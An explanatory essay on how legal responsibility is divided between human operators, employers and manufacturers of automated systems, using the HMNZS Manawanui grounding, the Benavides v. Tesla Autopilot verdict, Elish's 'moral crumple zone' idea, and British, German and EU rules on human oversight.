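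Ships' crews need to be clear about who is in charge, because the master may walk onto the bridge during an emergency. Under the STCW Code, the officer of the watch remains responsible for safe navigation until the master explicitly takes over and both understand that this has happened. The officer must call the master when in doubt, but if immediate action is necessary, the officer must take it without waiting for the master to arrive.

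Regulators also set minimum crew sizes. US rules require airlines to use at least two pilots, one of them designated pilot in command. European rules require at least two on jet flights at night or on instruments, which includes practically every airline flight. Manufacturers who want one pilot to fly alone during cruise would have to persuade regulators to change these rules or apply them differently.

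In April 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring most trains to have at least two crew members. Some small railways could continue or start one-person operations under set conditions, and other railways could apply for special approval after assessing the risks. The rule was stricter for trains carrying large quantities of certain dangerous materials. When the agency first proposed such a rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable or conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. The case for the rule therefore rested largely on what a second person does, such as helping in an emergency or protecting a blocked crossing.

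An employer can meet the minimum crew size and still be negligent, as an airline may be if it puts two exhausted pilots in a cockpit. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), the House of Lords held that an employer must provide competent staff, proper equipment, a safe system of work and effective supervision, and cannot escape this duty by delegating it to a manager. An employer is usually also liable to outsiders for its employees' carelessness at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This gives injured people a defendant who can afford to pay, and gives the employer a reason to check whether its staff are keeping watch.

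### HMNZS Manawanui

The loss of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui shows how a crew can fail together. On 5 October 2024, the ship was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. An officer of the watch was in charge of the ship, with a more senior supervisor beside them. A lookout and a survey operator were also on watch, and two other people were on the bridge discussing the survey.

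NZDF's *Court of Inquiry*, the report of an inquiry convened by the head of the navy, reconstructed what happened from the ship's voyage recorder:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship is heading for the reef, and about now someone engages the autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn right, but the ship keeps its heading |
| 18:15:57 | The officer tells the supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard" |
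| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power, but they keep pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the commanding officer to the bridge |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

The crew had just over three minutes between the first failed turn and the grounding. The inquiry found no evidence of a steering or power failure. The ship was in autopilot, so it held its course despite the officer's commands to turn. Extra power meant to stop it instead drove it onto the reef at nearly twice its earlier speed. Everyone survived, but the ship sank the next day.

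The supervisor suggested using the bow thruster and turning the other way, and he agreed when the officer proposed going astern. But neither of them realised that the autopilot was still on, and the crew took the problem for a thruster failure. Having another person there did not produce a different explanation of the cause. The commanding officer arrived 39 seconds before the impact, heard that the engines were full astern and had no time to diagnose the problem from scratch. The captain of Air France 447 was in a similar position.

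The crew of HMNZS Manawanui wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure. The standard response to such a failure begins with checking that the ship is under manual control, according to NZDF's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, but nobody made that check. If the crew had followed the procedure, they could have recovered without understanding the problem.

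The inquiry also found twelve contributing factors, including training and supervision, which NZDF summarises in *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025). The supervisor had not completed all the training on the ship's thrusters, and neither he nor the commanding officer held the required certification for that ship. Nobody had clearly defined the supervisor's role. The navy had sent the ship to do a survey, although the inquiry could find no evidence that the navy had approved it for surveying. A second person can also add to the workload as well as share it. The inquiry thought the supervisor could have chosen a better time to ask the officer of the watch a question, which the officer said had distracted him.

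A court of inquiry cannot find anyone guilty, as DCN's *Final sinking report finds additional causes* noted. Criminal responsibility is a matter for a court martial, and on 2 March 2026 the navy announced charges against three officers in NZDF's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026). PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026) gave the details:

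| Officer | Charge | What the prosecution alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the watch | Negligently causing a ship to be lost | Turned towards the reef and failed to switch to manual control in time |
| Supervisor | Negligently permitting a ship to be lost | Failed to supervise properly and ensure that the ship avoided the reef |
| Commanding officer | Negligently permitting a ship to be lost or, alternatively, failing to perform a duty | Was away from the bridge within a nautical mile of a known reef |
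| Commanding officer | Failing to perform a duty | Did not ensure that there was a suitable plan for the risks of the survey |

The prosecution has divided the supervision of one autopilot into separate duties, so having others on the bridge protects no one from a charge. The officer at the controls answers for the action, the supervisor for failing to correct it, and the commander for being absent and for the planning beforehand.

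These are allegations, and none of the officers had entered a plea when the navy laid the charges. The commanding officer's lawyer indicated that she would defend the charges. The maximum penalty for negligently causing a ship to be lost is two years' imprisonment, according to RNZ's *Naval officers face charges over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026).

The supervisor's case is the hardest to judge from the inquiry's findings. It seems unfair to punish him for failing in a role that the navy had neither defined nor fully trained him for. But the inquiry found that people commonly understood the role to include safety oversight, and a reasonable supervisor who did not understand the thrusters might have insisted on staying further from the reef. The inquiry made its findings on the balance of probabilities, so the prosecution cannot simply rely on them to prove a criminal charge.

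### Sharing the blame with a manufacturer

In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

In August 2025, a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The driver had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* gives the award against Tesla as follows:

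| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, divided between them | $200 million |
| Total | About $243 million |

The compensation covers only Tesla's share of the loss. If that $42.6 million is 33% of the total, the jury put the whole loss at about $129 million. The punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla, so the driver's share of the blame does not reduce them in the same way.

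It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most US states a driver who is more than half to blame for a crash recovers nothing. A driver who sued Tesla with the same 67–33 split would therefore usually lose. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. Tesla had earlier defended itself successfully by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not liable, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

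The victims' lawyers argued that the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check the driver's attention, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups in support of Tesla, replies that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. The standard for a design under Florida law is the technology available when the company made the product, and the brief argues that ordinary buyers did not expect these features at that time. It also warns that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

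The argument about the accelerator is strong, because a driver who is controlling the speed has less reason to expect the car to stop, and a further warning might not have made him look up. The argument about what was possible in 2019 is weaker. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that monitored the driver and software that allowed hands-free driving only on mapped motorways. These features were rare, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows why some courts do not accept rarity as an excuse. That was a maritime case, however, and does not bind a court applying Florida's product law.

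Even so, the missing features matter only if they would have changed the outcome. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, the driver might have left the phone on the floor, knowing that he was steering. Or he might have reached for it anyway, as drivers did before cars could steer themselves. The jury had to choose between these possibilities with no direct evidence of what would have happened. Giving Tesla a third of the responsibility is a reasonable compromise if the jurors thought the system made his behaviour more likely, but nobody could calculate that figure from the evidence.

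In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the verdict or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek). The appeal was still pending in July 2026, the date of the latest development listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

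The punitive award may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the judges count only Tesla's share of the compensation and about $387 million if they count all of it, so the result could depend on which figure they use. Reducing the award on that ground would not change how the blame was divided.

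### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design had misled them.

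The Tempe crash partly fits the argument because prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The Manawanui charges raise a similar concern. The inquiry found faults across the navy in training, planning and the approval of ships for particular tasks, but only three people from the ship face a court martial.

The main reply to Elish's argument is that attentive operators do prevent harm. Investigators concluded that someone watching the road in Tempe would probably have avoided the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. If the law never held inattentive operators responsible, they would have less reason to watch, and people on the road or at sea would be less protected. But Elish's argument does not require excusing them. An operator can be at fault while others share the responsibility, as the *Benavides* jury decided.

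The less time, information and authority an operator has, the more of the blame should fall on whoever designed the job. Motin had a working radar, full authority over his ship and more than half an hour, so his case is a poor example of a crumple zone, whatever the investigators find about the owner. The Manawanui's officers also had authority, but they had only about three minutes and incomplete training. Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots put crews in a still worse position, facing several conflicting warnings at once.

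Elish's argument is weaker as a description of how courts usually behave. She chose a few well-known accidents, and in civil cases plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to pursue the company, which has more money than the operator. Criminal law is more likely to produce the pattern she describes, because prosecutors can often prove what one person did on a particular night more easily than they can prove that a company's management was grossly negligent over several years.

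### Laws that move the duty

Legislators can decide in advance who answers for an automated system. Three European laws do this in different ways:

| Law | Who takes on responsibility | What the human still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A company that the government authorises to answer for how the car drives | Stay fit to drive and respond to a takeover request |
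| Germany's Road Traffic Act, for cars with a driver | The vehicle's keeper pays for harm without proof of fault, and the driver remains the driver in law | Take over on request, or when the need is obvious |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act, for driverless vehicles | The keeper, the manufacturer and a technical supervisor each have set duties | The supervisor approves manoeuvres or switches the vehicle off when necessary |
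| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Understand the system's limits, and override or stop it when necessary |

Britain's law goes furthest in protecting the person in the driving seat. While an approved self-driving feature is on, that person, the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives. A regulator can fine the company behind the feature or suspend its authorisation, and managers who conceal safety information can be prosecuted. The user loses this protection if the time for responding to a takeover request runs out. Users remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

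Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a highly automated system is driving. But they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended.

The two countries therefore treat a silent failure differently. Suppose a tyre bursts and the car carries on without issuing a takeover request. A British user who waited for one would generally commit no driving offence, while a German driver who felt the car shaking might be at fault for doing nothing. The German rule makes use of a person who notices the problem, but it is hard to say what should be obvious to someone who is allowed to read a book. The British rule is clearer, and it gives the company a stronger reason to build a car that detects its own failures.

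German law makes it easier for an injured bystander to get compensation, because the keeper of a vehicle is liable without proof of carelessness. Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash caused by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In both countries, the victim can be compensated before experts agree about response times.

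None of this would help a driver using BlueCruise or a similar Level 2 system. British law does not count such a car as self-driving, and the German rule that lets drivers look away does not cover it. The driver therefore remains responsible for watching the road, as under the UN vehicle rules.

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, including some that sort job applications or identify people by their faces, but it leaves most requirements for cars, ships and aircraft to separate rules. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice signs of trouble and stop the systems safely. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority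 and support. An employer would be unlikely to comply if it gave the job to someone who is not allowed to overrule the machine.

Article 14 adds a two-person check for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can make an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the check disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

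The word "separately" is the most useful part of the rule, because people who share a check tend to put in less effort. But two people looking at the same blurred image may still make the same mistake. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches. Both would confirm only 1% if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. An organisation could reduce this problem by having the second person decide before learning the first person's conclusion, and by recording each person's decision.

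These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules for biometric identification and the other uses listed in the Act, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.
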